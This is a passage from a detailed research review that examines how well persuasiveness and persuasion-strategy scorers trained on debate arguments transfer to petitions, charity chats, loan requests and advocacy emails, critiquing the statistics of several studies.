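### What went with success in 45,377 petitions

The Change.org research that Florida International University reported on does cover requests. For *A Multi-Appeal Model of Persuasion for Online Petition Success*, Chen, Deng and colleagues (2019) collected 45,377 petitions started by US users. They measured success by the number of signatures and by "victory", which Change.org grants when the person or organisation addressed responds satisfactorily. Only 3,514 petitions (7.7%) were victories.

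The team counted eight kinds of words with General Inquirer, a set of word lists from the 1960s. It then related each kind's share of the text to both outcomes, controlling for the petition's length, signature goal, category and type of target, among other things. The last two columns show the change associated with a one-percentage-point increase in each kind's share.

| Words counted | Expected effect | Standard deviation (points) | Odds of victory | Signatures |
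|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning (causes, quantities, times) | Help | 5.5 | −2.0% | −1.0% |
| Knowledge ("fact", "evidence") | Help | 2.3 | +2.6% | +1.1% |
| Overstatement ("enormous", "always") | Hurt | 2.5 | No clear link | −1.0% |
| Understatement ("seem", "appear") | Hurt | 1.7 | −4.5% | −1.8% |
| Positive emotion ("great", "improve") | Help | 2.8 | No clear link | +0.9% |
| Negative emotion ("shame", "hassle") | Hurt | 2.3 | −4.0% | No clear link |
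| Moral judgement ("right", "God") | Hurt | 1.3 | No clear link | −1.3% |
| Obligation ("should", "must") | Hurt | 0.8 | −7.6% | −5.8% |

Only the result for reasoning contradicted Chen and colleagues' predictions. The result for moral language went against popular belief, but they had expected moral language to put people off.

The large figures for obligation describe an increase of one percentage point, which would more than triple such words because they make up only 0.4% of the average petition. It's fairer to compare petitions that differ by one standard deviation, a more ordinary gap. One standard deviation more reasoning words goes with 5% fewer signatures and 10% lower odds of victory, which would take a petition from a 7.7% chance to about 7.0%. The same increase in moral judgement goes with about 2% fewer signatures. Length is much more strongly related to signatures. A petition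 twice as long has about 19% more, perhaps because people who write more also work harder to promote their petition.

The reasoning category covers a sixth of all the words, including those for causes, numbers, times, places and colours. A petition full of dates and figures would therefore score high on reasoning without containing much of an argument. The category's breadth also makes the results hard to compare with the Persuasion Index. Words about knowledge were associated with success here, as evidence was in three of Gong's corpora, but the two studies define their categories differently. Gong's team counts a number as evidence, while Chen's word lists can count it as reasoning, which was negatively associated with success.

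The moral list includes "right", so if the script simply counted words, it would have treated "right now" as a moral judgement.

These are all correlations, and three quarters of the petitions had no stated category, so differences between causes could explain some of the correlations. *Understanding Supporters Response to Online Petitions* (2025) reports that the influence of such appeals on Change.org varies with cultural values, which is another reason not to treat these numbers as fixed.

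A petition has two audiences, a feature listed in the opening table. The public signs it, and an official or company decides whether to grant it. The two outcomes illustrate this difference. Negative emotion was associated with fewer victories but had no clear relation to signatures, while positive emotion was associated with more signatures but not more victories. A single score for a petition would have to leave out one of these audiences.

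### Different texts or different judges?

Gong and colleagues suggest that structured debate leads audiences to weigh arguments carefully and reward logic, while informal settings give more weight to cues. This seems doubtful for Change My View. A poster who has invited people to challenge an opinion should be among the most motivated readers in any of the corpora, yet logic has no detectable relation to success there. (Counting connectives is, admittedly, a crude measure of logic.)

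The coefficients may instead differ because the texts in each corpus were judged by different people answering different questions. A UKPConvArg worker, told to be objective, may well look for a "because" as a sign that the writer gave reasons, while a Change My View poster doesn't need to. The same texts could produce different coefficients under these two questions, even if the rhetoric worked the same way. The table sorts the coefficients for logic by text and question.

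| Texts | Crowd workers pick the better argument | Readers report their own opinion | Readers give or sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 0.49 | – | – |
| IBM | 0.05 | – | – |
| Change My View | – | 0.02 | – |
| Anthropic | – | 0.00 | – |
| Appeals and petitions | – | – | – |

No row has more than one entry, so a change of question always comes with a change of texts. Comparing UKPConvArg with the IBM corpus still helps a little. Both use choices between pairs of debate arguments, but their logic coefficients differ by about four standard errors. The type of judgement alone can't easily explain that gap, although the exact instructions might. The difference between debates and requests can't explain it either, because both corpora consist of debate arguments.

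Noise in the labels can't explain all of the differences, because it would shrink every coefficient by roughly the same proportion, as would the switch from pairs to single texts. The coefficient for evidence on Change My View is 30% of its value in UKPConvArg. If the coefficient for logic had shrunk by the same proportion, it would be about 0.15, but the 95% interval for the actual estimate runs from −0.03 to 0.08. Noise probably explains part of the general decline, since GPT-4o, with no training on any of the four datasets, also did far better on UKPConvArg than on the others.

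A fairly cheap study could test whether the gap comes from the texts or from the judges and their instructions. A researcher could give crowd workers the UKPConvArg instructions, have them judge Tan and colleagues' matched pairs of Change My View replies, and fit the same model to their choices. The judges and their instructions would be responsible if the logic coefficient rose towards 0.5, and the texts would be responsible if it stayed near zero.

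Extending this to requests takes an experiment. The researcher would write arguments and appeals on the same subjects and at the same length, each in two versions, with and without explicit reasons. Readers from a single pool would each get one text at random. Half would say whether they found it convincing, and the other half would get the chance to act on it by giving up part of a bonus payment. The analysis could then use this equation:

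log-odds of success = a + b·x + c·x·R + d·x·Q + e·R + f·Q

Here x is 1 if the text gives reasons, R is 1 if it is a request, and Q is 1 if success means a gift instead of a favourable judgement. A nonzero c would mean that reasons work differently in requests, even when the same kind of reader answers the same question. A nonzero d would mean that the result depends on what the researcher measured.

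If adding reasons to an appeal raised the share of readers who give from 50% to 54%, about the size of the evidence effect on Change My View, an experiment would need roughly 2,450 readers for each version of the appeal to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Testing whether the effect differs between appeals and arguments would take several times as many readers.

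## Debate-trained models tested on charity appeals, petitions and advocacy emails

Two studies have tested debate-trained models on texts that make a request. In the newer one, Ji and colleagues tested whether their strategy classifier, trained on simulated debates, could still find strategies outside debates. They compared its results with labels that other researchers had given to charity chats, loan requests and petitions. Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman (2022), in *An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion*, applied a scorer trained on debate arguments to political emails and recorded which recipients acted, to test whether its scores help to predict behaviour.

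### Training on simulated debates

In many labelled corpora, a model can learn to use an argument's topic to predict its label. If most of the emotional arguments in a corpus concern abortion, for example, the model can learn to treat the word "abortion" as a sign of emotion, which fails on any other subject. Ji's team designed its simulated debates to remove this shortcut.

The team started from 475 keywords in Opposing Viewpoints, a reference database on disputed issues in the United States. Two annotators kept the 146 on which both saw opposing views in public discussion. GPT-4o turned each keyword into a pair of stances, such as legalizing marijuana and not legalizing it. For each topic, the two debating agents held two debates for each of the four strategies, one using the strategy and one avoiding it, for a total of eight. Another agent checked whether each argument followed its instruction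 and could ask for up to two revisions.

As a result, every topic had arguments with and without each strategy, and topic words alone could no longer predict the label. The 11,420 arguments averaged 63 words. The team fine-tuned both RoBERTa and a larger model, Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, to reproduce GPT-4o's ratings. RoBERTa had the higher rank correlation in all 12 comparisons.

To test the method on new topics, Ji and colleagues trained RoBERTa on arguments from 101 political topics. They then used it to score held-back arguments from the same topics, arguments on 20 other political topics, and arguments on 25 nonpolitical topics. They also trained a final model on arguments from all the topics and made two comparisons between its scores and human ratings. All the figures below are rank correlations.

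| Strategy | GPT-4o labels, same topics | GPT-4o labels, new political topics | GPT-4o labels, non-political topics | Human ratings, simulated debates | Human ratings, presidential debates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 0.870 | 0.865 | 0.850 | 0.607 | 0.618 |
| Empirical | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.913 | 0.637 | 0.614 |
| Emotional | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.887 | 0.644 | 0.567 |
| Moral | 0.939 | 0.935 | 0.915 | 0.729 | 0.618 |

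The correlations with GPT-4o's labels hardly fell on new topics. The largest drop was 0.024, for moral arguments, and the emotional score correlated slightly better on non-political topics than on familiar ones. So the control over topics seems to have worked. But only the topics changed, since the same kind of agents wrote all the texts under the same instructions, and GPT-4o labelled all of them. Ji and colleagues call the non-political test "cross-domain", but every text in it is still a simulated debate argument, so the term could mislead someone who wants to score fundraising letters.

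The errors grew more than the correlations would suggest. For moral arguments, the root mean square error (a typical distance between score and label) rose from 0.102 on familiar topics to 0.132 on non-political ones. This can happen when a scorer keeps texts in the right order but is poorly calibrated, with scores that run too high or too low, so that the same score no longer means the same level of moral appeal. That would matter little for ranking texts, but it would affect a count of how many score above 0.5.

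### Agreement with people

For the human comparison, 355 college-educated participants took a short course and a quiz on the four definitions. Each then rated eight simulated arguments and two from presidential debates held between 2000 and 2012. The team kept the arguments that had at least three raters, 587 simulated and 147 presidential, and averaged the ratings for each.

The correlations of 0.61 to 0.73 are lower than the earlier figures above 0.9, but noise in the human averages limits how high they could be. On average, a participant's ratings correlated at only 0.33 with the mean ratings of the other people who rated the same arguments. A rough calculation from this figure, assuming that raters make independent errors, puts the noise ceiling (the highest correlation that any scorer could reach with these averages) at about 0.7 to 0.75. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with people's at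 0.60 to 0.72, so RoBERTa matched people about as well as GPT-4o, which had supplied its labels.

The participants and GPT-4o learned the definitions from the same pool of examples, which probably raised their agreement. Readers with a different idea of "emotional" would presumably agree less with the scores.

The presidential debates are a harder test because the arguments came from politicians rather than language models. The correlation for moral arguments fell from 0.73 to 0.62, slightly more than chance would usually explain in samples of this size. The other three changes are small enough to be due to chance. With 147 arguments, the true value behind the 0.62 correlation could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.7.

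These results give moderate support to historians who want to track political language using these scores. Ji and colleagues did so with 3,307 arguments from debates between 1960 and 2020, and found that emotional and moral scores rose relative to causal and empirical ones by about 0.01 per four-year election cycle. However, the human ratings begin in 2000, so they can't show whether the scores mean the same thing for Kennedy and Nixon as for Obama and Romney. A gradual change in vocabulary could produce part of such a small shift.

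### The test on other corpora

For the external test, Ji and colleagues applied the final model to four corpora in which other researchers had marked strategies with yes-or-no labels. For each of their own strategies, they chose the closest label, averaged the model's scores for texts with that label, and subtracted the average for the other texts.

| Model's score | Kind of text | Label in the corpus | Difference in mean score |
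|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Presidential debates | Slippery slope | 0.409 |
| Causal | Presidential debates | False cause | 0.193 |
| Causal | Charity chats | Logical appeal | 0.047 |
| Empirical | Charity chats | Credibility appeal | 0.147 |
| Empirical | Presidential debates | Appeal to authority | 0.100 |
| Empirical | Pizza and loan requests | Evidence | 0.059 |
| Emotional | Presidential debates | Appeal to emotion | 0.200 |
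| Emotional | Charity chats | Personal story | 0.160 |
| Moral | Petitions | Moral emotion | 0.225 |

One step on GPT-4o's five-point rating scale equals 0.25 here, so the causal score for a slippery slope is more than a step and a half above the average for the other debate texts. For a logical appeal in a charity chat, the gap is less than a fifth of a step. All nine differences are positive and statistically significant, so the model's scores at least move in the right direction in every case.

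Ji and colleagues conclude that the model "performs best on debate-like arguments with formal argumentative structures". Their causal results fit this conclusion well, since both debate figures are far above the charity figure. The emotional results also fit, but 0.200 and 0.160 are fairly close and the study gives no margin of error for either.

The results suggest the opposite. The model separated credibility appeals in charity chats (0.147) better than appeals to authority in debates (0.100), and only the pizza and loan requests scored below both. The moral score cannot support the conclusion either, because the test includes no moral label from a debate. The petition figure is the second largest in the table. A charity or campaign that has read only the conclusion might expect poor results on petitions, but there is no evidence for this.

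### Labels that only roughly match

A difference between two rows of that table could come from the kind of text, which is what a user wants to know about, or from the labels. Ji and colleagues describe the labels as "only approximate matches" to their strategies, and the original definitions show how approximate some of the matches are.

The charity row for causal arguments is the clearest case. Wang and colleagues define a logical appeal as the use of reasoning and evidence, which covers two of Ji's four strategies. Their examples include a causal claim, that a donation could help many young children, and a sentence with no causal claim, "You should feel proud of the decision you have made today". Causal claims also appear under other labels. "Even five cents can help save children's life" predicts a consequence, but Wang's team gives it as an example of foot-in-the-door, the strategy of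 asking for a small gift first. A perfect detector of causal arguments would score that sentence high, and the test would count that as an error.

So the figure of 0.047 can't show how much of the problem lies in the model. But the model is at least partly at fault, because some of the comparison is easy. About 40% of the 4,313 labelled sentences in the charity corpus use no strategy, and many of these are greetings or practical remarks, so a working causal detector should at least be able to distinguish "Your donation could help" from "Hello".

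Ji and colleagues report emotional scores for the 91 sentences labelled "personal story" in Wang's corpus, which is an odd choice because the corpus also has 237 sentences labelled "emotion appeal". They publish no emotional scores for the emotion appeals. One of Wang's examples of a personal story, "I like to give a little money to charity each month", is not very emotional, and Ji and colleagues define anecdotes as a form of empirical argument. The model's emotional score still rose by 0.160 on the personal stories, perhaps because many stories about children in need are moving.

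The labels in the requests corpus differ even more from Ji's. Chen and Yang (2021), in *Weakly-Supervised Hierarchical Models for Predicting Persuasion Strategies*, collected posts from three places where people ask strangers for help: a Reddit forum for free pizzas, another for loans with interest, and Kiva, a website for interest-free loans. (Ji and colleagues mention "renting" requests, but probably mean borrowing, since Chen and Yang collected no renting requests.) Four research assistants labelled the sentences with eight strategies. In this corpus, "evidence" means any concrete fact that supports the request, such as "There is a Pizza Hut and a Dominos near me".

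A model that learned about evidence from debates, where it mostly means studies, statistics and examples, should give that sentence a low score. Chen and Yang's scheme puts "She has already repaid 2 previous loans" under "credibility", so the external test counts it as a text without evidence, although a lender would consider it some of the best evidence. The small difference of 0.059 may therefore reflect the two meanings of "evidence" more than the model's ability to read requests. The model's "empirical" score is still a poor guide for a user who wants to find the facts that matter to a lender, because it wasn't built to find them.

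Chen and Yang's corpus would allow two further tests. Its "impact" label covers sentences such as "This loan will help him with his business", which are close to Ji's idea of a causal argument. The corpus also records which requests on the two Reddit forums succeeded (30.1% of the pizza requests and 48.5% of the loan requests). Ji and colleagues report no comparison with the impact labels or the request outcomes.

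Some of the difficulty on charity chats would remain even with better labels. Wang's team trained a classifier on the charity chats and tested it on held-back sentences from the same corpus. Its macro F1, the average F1 score across classes, was only 0.60. A newer model would probably do better than this one from 2019, but its errors came partly from sentences that do two things at once, such as personal stories that contain emotional words and requests for small gifts that describe their benefits.

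Length may also matter. The simulated arguments average 63 words, enough for a cause, a consequence and a conclusion. Wang's team labelled single sentences, and the persuaders' whole turns averaged only 23 words. If a persuader describes the problem in one sentence and the effect of a gift in the next, neither sentence contains a full causal argument. Scoring complete letters could give better results than this test suggests, or worse ones, because a long letter mixes strategies that the simulated debates kept apart.

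### Fallacies as the standard for debates

All the debate labels in the test mark faulty arguments. In *Fallacious Argument Classification in Political Debates*, Goffredo, Haddadan and colleagues (2022) searched 31 US presidential debates for six types of fallacy and found 1,628 instances. The six include the slippery slope, which predicts an exaggerated outcome from a single step, and false cause, which treats two events that occur together as cause and effect.

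Ji and colleagues see this as a strength, because the model detects the form of causal reasoning whether or not the reasoning is sound. A strategy label should work that way. But a slippery slope is an extreme causal argument, in which one thing leads dramatically to another, and an ordinary sound argument might raise the causal score much less. Two of the three causal figures therefore come from unusual texts, and both favour debates.

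The comparison group has a similar effect. Goffredo's corpus consists of fallacies, so Ji's "other" texts are most likely the remaining fallacies. For slippery slopes, about 65% of these are appeals to emotion, and others are insults such as "Such a nasty woman!" or slogans such as "Make America great again!". Almost any causal argument would stand out among them. Appeals to emotion are harder to distinguish, since insults and slogans are emotional too. The 0.409 for slippery slopes is therefore probably too high, while the 0.200 for appeals to emotion may be too low.

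There are also few examples of causal fallacies, with 57 slippery slopes and 69 false causes compared with 1,016 appeals to emotion. Three annotators labelled a shared sample to measure their agreement, but it contained neither causal fallacy. Their agreement was 0.46 for appeals to emotion and 0.58 for appeals to authority, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their agreement on slippery slopes, the label behind the largest difference in Ji's results, is unknown.

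### Averages without a spread

Even with perfect labels, a user can't work out from a difference in means how often the model is right about a single text. Suppose logical appeals average 0.247 and other charity sentences average 0.200. If nearly all sentences score within 0.01 of their group's average, the model separates the two groups almost perfectly. But if scores typically lie 0.2 away from the average, the groups overlap so much that a single score is little help in telling which group a sentence belongs to.

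The published results give the mean scores without their spread, so a user can't convert them into an AUC or compare them fairly between corpora. A model might score every short chat message between 0.1 and 0.3, which would make the difference between means small even if the model ranked the messages well.

A difference in scores can be statistically significant but too small for a charity to rely on when sorting sentences. With 325 logical appeals among 4,313 sentences, even a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation would pass the strict threshold of p < 0.001.

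The results also include only the score that should match each label, not the other three. If the emotional score rose by 0.2 on petition sentences with moral emotion, about as much as the moral score did, the moral score might be measuring strong feeling rather than morality. A user who wants four separate scores needs to know that they respond to different things.

### The petition sentence in the prompt

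This question is most pressing for the moral result, because its label covers all four kinds of moral emotion that Kim and colleagues distinguished, including praise. A sentence thanking nurses would count, even if it made no argument about right and wrong.

The test is also less independent than it appears, because Ji's team took some of the examples in GPT-4o's labeling prompt from the petition corpus. The prompt, which was used to label the simulated debates, contained two examples of each strategy. One of the emotional examples, which contrasts footballers' "disgusting weekly salaries" with health workers risking their lives, matches the text of *Enforce pay cuts to footballers during the COVID-19 pandemic*, a petition that UK Parliament rejected.

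This overlap can't have inflated the result by much, because the prompt contained only eight examples and RoBERTa learned from GPT-4o's ratings of other texts. But the example also conflicts with the test's labels. Disgust at someone else's behaviour is labelled a moral emotion in the petition corpus, and Ji and colleagues say that they count moral emotions as moral persuasion too. Yet their prompt presents this sentence as an example of an emotional argument. GPT-4o may have learned to assign outrage to the emotional score, in which case the model trained on its ratings would miss some of the sentences that the test counts as moral. The 0.225 might have been higher with a better example.

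The invented sentence about the closed library is of the same type. If a campaigner scored it with Ji's model, the emotional score, the moral score or both would probably be high, but the campaigner would have little basis for interpreting the difference between them.

Ji and colleagues list training only on debates as a limitation and suggest adding simulated advertising or fundraising. That could help with vocabulary and length, but someone would still have to decide what counts as "evidence" in a loan request before generating the training texts. Until then, the case for using the model on charity appeals is weakest for causal arguments and somewhat better for references to credible sources. The case for using it on petitions is good enough to justify a local check.

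### Separating the message from its audience

Unlike these results, the earlier study by Kornilova and colleagues covers whether people acted. The researchers had this data because they worked at FiscalNote, which had access to a platform that organisations use to send political emails. Each email asked its recipients to do something, such as urge their legislators to vote for a bill. The data cover 7,067 campaigns from 328 organisations and 63,795 recipients, with about two million records of whether a recipient took the requested action.

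Raw response rates would be a poor measure of these emails, because organisations write to different people. Kornilova's team borrowed a solution from educational testing, where a student's result depends on both the student's ability and the difficulty of the question. In the Rasch model, named after the statistician Georg Rasch, the probability that recipient i acts on email j is:

P(i acts on j) = σ(αᵢ − βⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

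Here αᵢ describes how readily the recipient acts, and βⱼ describes how hard it is to get people to act on the email. The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%.

Suppose an organisation sends email A to its keenest supporters, who all have an α of 1, and 40% of them act. It sends email B to people who seldom respond, with an α of −1, and 30% act. Solving the equation gives a β of about 1.4 for A and −0.15 for B, so B is much easier to act on, even though a smaller share of its recipients acted. If both emails went to average recipients, with an α of 0, 20% would act on A and 54% on B.

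In practice α is unknown, so the fitting program estimates it together with β from all the responses. This works only if each person receives several emails and each email reaches several people. Kornilova and colleagues kept recipients who had received between 15 and 100 emails and had acted on 5% to 95% of them. About a quarter of these recipients received mail from more than one organisation, which helps put the organisations' emails on a common scale.

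The team calculated β as a weighted sum of an email's features, such as its length or the proportion of emotional words, because a separate β for every old email wouldn't help with a new one. Scores from other models can be included as features, and their fitted weights show how each score relates to action.

For the emails, the team used a version with one more number per email:

P(i acts on j) = σ(αᵢφⱼ − βⱼ)

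The new term φⱼ determines how strongly the response depends on who receives the email. It makes α harder to interpret, because α no longer means simply readiness to act. For example, suppose one email has a φ of 1.5 and a β of 0.5, and another has a φ of 0.5 and a β of 0. A recipient with an α of 1 would act on the first with a probability of 73% and on the second with a probability of 62%. For a recipient with an α of −1, the probabilities are 12% and 38%, so the second email works better for that recipient.

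The plain Rasch model rules this out because it puts emails in the same order for everybody. *Rating the Raters* (2026) calls this kind of invariance a central commitment of the Rasch tradition, in which researchers expect the data to fit the model rather than the model to fit the data. The paper applies a version with several facets to language models that rate texts, treating the rater as one source of variation among others. A persuasion scorer that gives each text a single number also assumes a common order, usually without a test of that assumption. Kornilova and colleagues didn't report how the plain version performs on their emails, so their results can't show how badly the assumption fails there.

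### What the imported scores added

Kornilova's team scored the emails with two models trained on other kinds of persuasive text. The first was a BERT model that the team trained on arguments Gretz and colleagues had collected for debate speeches. Because those arguments are short, the team scored each sentence of an email separately and summarized the scores in seven numbers, including the mean, the maximum and the 75th percentile. The second model, a classifier trained on Wang's charity chats, detected logical, emotional and credibility appeals in each sentence. The team used the average and the sum for each appeal, so the two models provided 13 features in all.

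The debate scorer rated many sentences unlike anything in its training data. Gretz and colleagues found that relevance to the issue was among the qualities most closely tied to a high rating. A greeting or an instruction to click a link isn't relevant to any issue in that sense, although the instruction may be the most important sentence in the email.

The table gives the results on emails that the model hadn't seen. Macro F1 here averages over people who acted and people who didn't.

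| Information used | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each recipient's past rate of acting | 0.710 | 0.415 |
| Recipient and organisation | 0.757 | 0.667 |
| Recipient, organisation and style | 0.781 | 0.708 |
| The same, without β | 0.750 | 0.653 |

Adding style features improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points and macro F1 by 0.04. The team tested these features only as a group, which combined the 13 imported features with more than 100 others, such as word lists for emotions and measures of how concrete the vocabulary is. The imported features may therefore account for some of the improvement or none of it.

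Most of the model's performance came from knowing who sent the email and who received it. The model had already learned an α for each recipient from other emails, but a charity writing to new donors wouldn't have an α for them.

The fitted weights are hard to interpret. In the emails, the 75th percentile of sentence quality had one of the highest weights and the mean had one of the lowest. Kornilova and colleagues call this contradictory and suggest more research on how sentence quality relates to document quality. They saw a similar pattern with the same scores on *New York Times* editorials. Opposite weights can arise when two features carry nearly the same information, because the model then uses the difference between them. Here, the difference would be large for an email with a few strong sentences among many weak ones. That mix might be a real sign of an effective email, or the weights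 might reflect noise.

The average score for logical appeals also had a high weight, while emotional and credibility appeals had smaller, negative weights. Kornilova and colleagues conclude that logical appeals are particularly effective. But nobody had labelled any of the emails by hand, so it isn't clear that the charity classifier found logical appeals in them. Its training sentences described how a gift would help children, and in an email about a bill it may have responded to any sentence that promised a benefit. Petrova and colleagues found that even in the charity chats, strategy categories did little to predict who would donate.

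The direction of the effect is uncertain too. In the published formula, a larger β makes action less likely, so a feature with a positive weight should discourage people from acting, but Kornilova and colleagues read positive weights as signs of a successful email. They may have reversed the sign in their program, since they also read a large α in the editorial data as resistance to persuasion, although the formula implies the opposite. Anyone citing the finding that logical appeals work should first check the sign in the team's public code.

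Fitting the model with and without the 13 imported features would directly test the borrowed scores. Kornilova and colleagues don't report this comparison, and outsiders can't run it on the same data because the company keeps the emails private to protect recipients.

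## Persuasiveness scores tested on corpora they were not trained on

With the exception of Kornilova and colleagues, who studied political emails, most researchers who test whether a persuasiveness score transfers use only arguments. For example, they train a model on posts from a debate website and test it on arguments written for pay, or train it on Reddit replies and test it on court transcripts. These experiments can't show how well a score would work on charity appeals, but they do show how much accuracy a scorer can lose even when the texts differ less than debates and appeals do, and they give some idea of why.

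### Two designs

In the simpler design, researchers train a separate model on each corpus and test each model on every corpus, so four corpora give 16 results. Four of these come from training and testing on different texts from the same corpus and serve as the baseline. The other 12 show how well a model trained on one corpus does on another.

The alternative is to train on all the corpora but one, test on the one left out, and repeat this for each corpus. This is closer to real use, since someone with a new kind of text would probably train on everything available. But the pooled training set is larger and more varied than a single corpus, and it may include a corpus so similar to the held-out one that the similarity alone could explain a good result.

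The size of the loss also depends on how the researchers measured the baseline. If they split a corpus at random, arguments on the same topic, such as gun control, end up in both the training and test texts, which makes the test easier. If they hold back whole topics, the baseline is lower, so the same transfer result looks like a smaller loss.

Gong and colleagues report results on four corpora, but they fitted a new model to each, so even good results don't show that a model would work on a corpus it wasn't trained on. Their coefficient for logic was strong only on UKPConvArg, which suggests why transfer might fail.

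### Leaving out one of five corpora

Ji and colleagues used the all-but-one design to test whether their strategy scores help predict persuasiveness. They fine-tuned BERT on five corpora of arguments, first within each corpus and then on four at a time. In a second version, they also gave the model the four strategy scores for each argument. This version turned the text into 128 numbers and the strategy scores into another 32, and predicted a rating from all 160. The table gives rank correlations between the predicted ratings and people's ratings.

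| Corpus | What the raters judged | Within the corpus | Held out | Held out, with strategy scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | Which of two arguments convinces more | 0.647 | 0.300 | 0.341 |
| IBM-Rank-30k | Fit for use in a speech | 0.502 | 0.290 | 0.309 |
| IBM-ArgQ | Fit for use in a speech | 0.456 | 0.380 | 0.400 |
| SwanRank | How easy the argument is to interpret | 0.670 | 0.349 | 0.389 |
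| IDEA | Persuasiveness from 1 to 6 | 0.263 | 0.052 | 0.053 |
| Mean | | 0.508 | 0.274 | 0.298 |

IBM-ArgQ is the earlier and smaller IBM collection, with about 5,300 arguments. Swanson and colleagues published SwanRank, a set of sentences from online debates, in 2015. Its raters judged clarity rather than persuasiveness. It appears under three names in the studies below and in Ji's. None of the five corpora contains charity appeals or petitions.

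The mean correlation between scores and ratings falls from 0.51 to 0.27. If both are roughly bell-shaped, a correlation of 0.51 means the scorer ranks two drafts in the same order as the raters about 68% of the time, and 0.27 means about 59%. On IDEA it would be about 52%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

The IDEA row may be the most informative for someone with a new kind of text, because IDEA is the only corpus that doesn't closely resemble any of the other four. A charity appeal wouldn't closely resemble any of the corpora either. The two IBM corpora share a rating question and a way of collecting arguments, and UKPConvArg and SwanRank both come from debate websites. IDEA's arguments come from the website of the International Debate Education Association, and each consists of a one-sentence assertion and a justification, rated by two people.

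One weakness of that comparison is that the model also did badly on IDEA when it trained on IDEA. With only 120 test arguments, the true value behind the 0.263 could be from about 0.1 to 0.4. Labels from two raters per argument may be too noisy for any model to predict well, in which case the 0.052 is due as much to noisy labels as to poor transfer.

Calibration also got worse. IBM-ArgQ kept a larger share of its correlation than any other corpus (it fell from 0.456 to 0.380), but its typical error grew the most, from 0.204 to 0.345 on a scale from 0 to 1. A cut-off such as 0.7 would therefore be unreliable on that corpus.

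The strategy scores raised the held-out correlation by 0.024 on average, about a tenth of what the model lost by changing corpus. The gain was largest on UKPConvArg and SwanRank, at about 0.04, and was only 0.001 on IDEA. Ji and colleagues describe the improvements as small but consistent, which is fair for four of the five corpora. A scorer that fails on a new corpus would still fail there with gains this small.

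### Source, question and size

A drop on a new corpus could occur because the texts come from a different source, the raters answered a different question, or the training set was too small. An older experiment helps to separate these causes. In *Towards a Holistic View on Argument Quality Prediction* (2022), Fromm, Berrendorf and colleagues ran both designs with BERT on four of the corpora that Ji's team later used, holding back whole topics for every test. A version of the study appeared as *Cross-Domain Argument Quality Estimation* (2023). The results are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely scores and ratings follow a straight line and are usually similar to rank correlations.

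| Trained on | Arguments | Tested on UKPConvArg | SwanRank | IBM-ArgQ | IBM-Rank-30k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UKPConvArg | 1,052 | 0.190 | 0.425 | 0.152 | 0.030 |
| SwanRank | 5,375 | 0.189 | 0.475 | 0.171 | 0.080 |
| IBM-ArgQ | 5,300 | 0.233 | 0.278 | 0.342 | 0.389 |
| IBM-Rank-30k | 30,497 | 0.262 | 0.370 | 0.383 | 0.481 |
| All but the test corpus | Varies | 0.233 | 0.491 | 0.384 | 0.465 |

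A model trained on IBM-ArgQ reaches 0.389 on IBM-Rank-30k, while one trained on SwanRank reaches only 0.080. The two training corpora are almost the same size, so a shortage of training texts can't explain the gap. The gap could come from the source of the arguments, because paid contributors wrote those in both IBM corpora, while SwanRank's come from debate websites. It could also come from the rating question, because raters for both IBM corpora said whether they would recommend the argument for a speech.

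The SwanRank column separates the effect of the texts' source from that of the question's wording. The raters for UKPConvArg and IBM both answered different questions from SwanRank's raters. But UKPConvArg shares SwanRank's source, and training on its 1,052 arguments gave better results on SwanRank than training on 30,497 arguments from IBM (0.425 against 0.370). Among these corpora, the source of the texts seems to matter more than the wording of the question. *The generalizability of argument quality dimensions in NLP models* (Nguyen, 2023), a master's thesis, is consistent with this. Models did not do much better on a corpus that measured the same aspect of quality as their training corpus than on one that measured a different aspect.

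This result should worry a charity more than it reassures one, because all of these rating questions are about how a reader judges an argument, and none is about whether the reader gave money. There is no reason to think that this difference is as harmless as the one between "convincing" and "easy to interpret".

Training on the larger IBM corpus instead of the smaller one raised the correlation on SwanRank from 0.278 to 0.370 and on UKPConvArg from 0.233 to 0.262. The larger corpus also covers 71 topics instead of 11, so the variety of topics may have helped rather than the number of arguments.

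A model trained on IBM-Rank-30k does moderately well on SwanRank, but a model trained on SwanRank fails almost completely on IBM-Rank-30k. A good result in one direction is therefore weak evidence of a good result in the other. Part of the reason may be that debate posts vary a great deal in clarity. A model can reach a fair correlation on SwanRank just by telling complete sentences from fragments, which is of little use on IBM's short, tidy arguments. This explanation is a guess that nobody has tested.

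The results in the bottom row look much more encouraging. On IBM-Rank-30k, a model that was not trained on that corpus reached 0.465, against 0.481 for a model that was. On each of the other three corpora, the model trained elsewhere did better than the one trained on that corpus. Fromm and colleagues conclude that a single model can estimate quality in different domains, and they recommend combining all available corpora.

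Relying heavily on these figures would be unwise. Every held-out corpus still had a related corpus in the pool, so none of the results in this row come from a new source. Three of the four pooled models were trained on SwanRank, and they scored 0.420 to 0.458 on its test texts, while the one that wasn't scored 0.491. Similarly, the three models trained on IBM-ArgQ scored 0.316 to 0.350 on it, and the one that wasn't scored 0.384. Training on a corpus shouldn't make a model worse at it. Either these figures vary by several hundredths from run to run or there is a mistake somewhere, and in both cases the small advantages over home training don't mean much.

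Ji's correlations fall by almost half while Fromm's don't fall at all, so the two studies seem to disagree badly. The averages over the four corpora they share show where they disagree.

| Study | Within the corpus | Held out |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 0.569 | 0.330 |
| Fromm and colleagues | 0.372 | 0.393 |

Ji and colleagues' held-out figures are fairly close to Fromm's, and most of the difference is in the baseline. On UKPConvArg, Ji's baseline is 0.647 and Fromm's is 0.190. Ji and colleagues appear to have split each corpus without regard to topic, which would allow the same topics to appear in both training and test data. Much of the drop they report may therefore come from the new topics in a new corpus, and would also have occurred within the original corpus if it had been split by topic.

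The two studies still disagree on IBM-Rank-30k, where the held-out correlation is 0.290 in one and 0.465 in the other, although both pools contained IBM-ArgQ. Fromm's model also read the topic alongside each argument, which may have helped. Gong and colleagues offer another possible reason, that training can be unstable. They trained RoBERTa ten times on each of their corpora, with a different random start each time and no tuning. On the IBM pairs, the F1 averaged 0.44 with a standard deviation of 0.21. A single run of a transfer test could therefore overstate or understate how well a model transfers.

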